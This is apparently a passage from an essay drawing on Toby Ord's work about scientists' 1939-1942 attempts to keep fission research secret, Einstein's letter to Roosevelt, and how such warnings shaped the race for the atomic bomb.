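1. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about possible bombs and said that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments and didn't mention secrecy at all.
2. In March the French published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing, and Fermi agreed to delay their papers after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.
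3. Szilard's friends then asked other laboratories to hold back. Leading British physicists promised support, as did Niels Bohr of Denmark and a group in Washington. Only the French had still to agree.
4. On 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish. Two weeks later *Nature* carried his team's estimate that each split atom releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction.

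Joliot had several reasons. He believed in open science, thought bombs were many years away and feared losing credit and funding to rivals. A press report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the key result, and he had heard only from two refugees, not from Fermi or Bohr.

His paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and both countries began official research. One refusal was enough to defeat the plan. If ten laboratories each independently have a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%.

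Szilard did better in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that described, in effect, how to make plutonium. Columbia kept Fermi's measurements of graphite secret, over Fermi's objections. That summer, as France collapsed, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The arrangement worked without a government order because by then the physicists could see the war coming.

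It is less clear whether the secrecy mattered. In the traditional account, the Germans wrongly rejected graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor, and Fermi's figures would have corrected them. But *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations* (2025) argues that German graphite was too impure to use and that the Americans succeeded because they had unusually pure petroleum coke. Ord notes that Soviet scientists published accurate graphite figures, which the Germans apparently missed. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that America was working on a bomb when well-known scientists stopped appearing in the journals.

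### Einstein's letter and what followed

Szilard was also trying to alert the American government. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the navy had already heard from Columbia in March 1939 but had asked only to be kept informed. So Szilard turned to Einstein, the most famous scientist in the world. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that an official keep in touch with the physicists, secure uranium and help find money for experiments, but he didn't ask for a bomb.

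Roosevelt's friend Alexander Sachs presented the letter on 11 October, and the president set up a uranium committee. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* calls this the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb's timing would have changed much without the letter. The committee paid for modest experiments, and by 1941 American officials thought a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. Ord puts spending at about $15 million over the first three years and $1.8 billion over the next three.

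A British study, the MAUD report of 1941, changed American minds by concluding that a bomb was feasible. The American committee's chairman filed the report away, and it got a hearing only after a visit from Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme. Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942, the month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to the Department of Energy's *Early Government Support (1939-1942)*.

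But the British programme had also started with a warning. In a secret memorandum, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the government that no shelter would protect people if Germany had the bomb, and that the best reply was to have one too. Ord thinks it very unlikely that America would have finished a bomb during the war without British help. So warnings sped up the bomb, but the famous one probably contributed least.

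The bomb would have come eventually. Once news of fission spread, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. The warnings mainly affected who built the bomb first and whether it arrived before the war ended. Ord judges that the race slightly accelerated the German programme and so probably raised the chance of a German bomb, but he still considers racing reasonable because the worst outcome was a bomb that only Hitler had. Germany never came close to building one, and in 1947 Einstein said that he would have done nothing had he known this.

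The physicists who warned about atomic weapons feared that Germany would build them, but the United States used its bombs on Japan. In 1945 Szilard petitioned for Japan to have a proper chance to surrender first, and he worried about an arms race with the Soviet Union. By then the physicists no longer controlled the response to their warning.

None of the seven warnings seems to have accelerated its danger like this. Nobody wanted what CFCs did to the ozone layer, whereas a government that learns a bomb is possible has a reason to build one before its enemies do. Synthetic DNA comes closest, because an attacker could use an official list of dangerous sequences to choose what to order if the list were precise enough to catch such orders.
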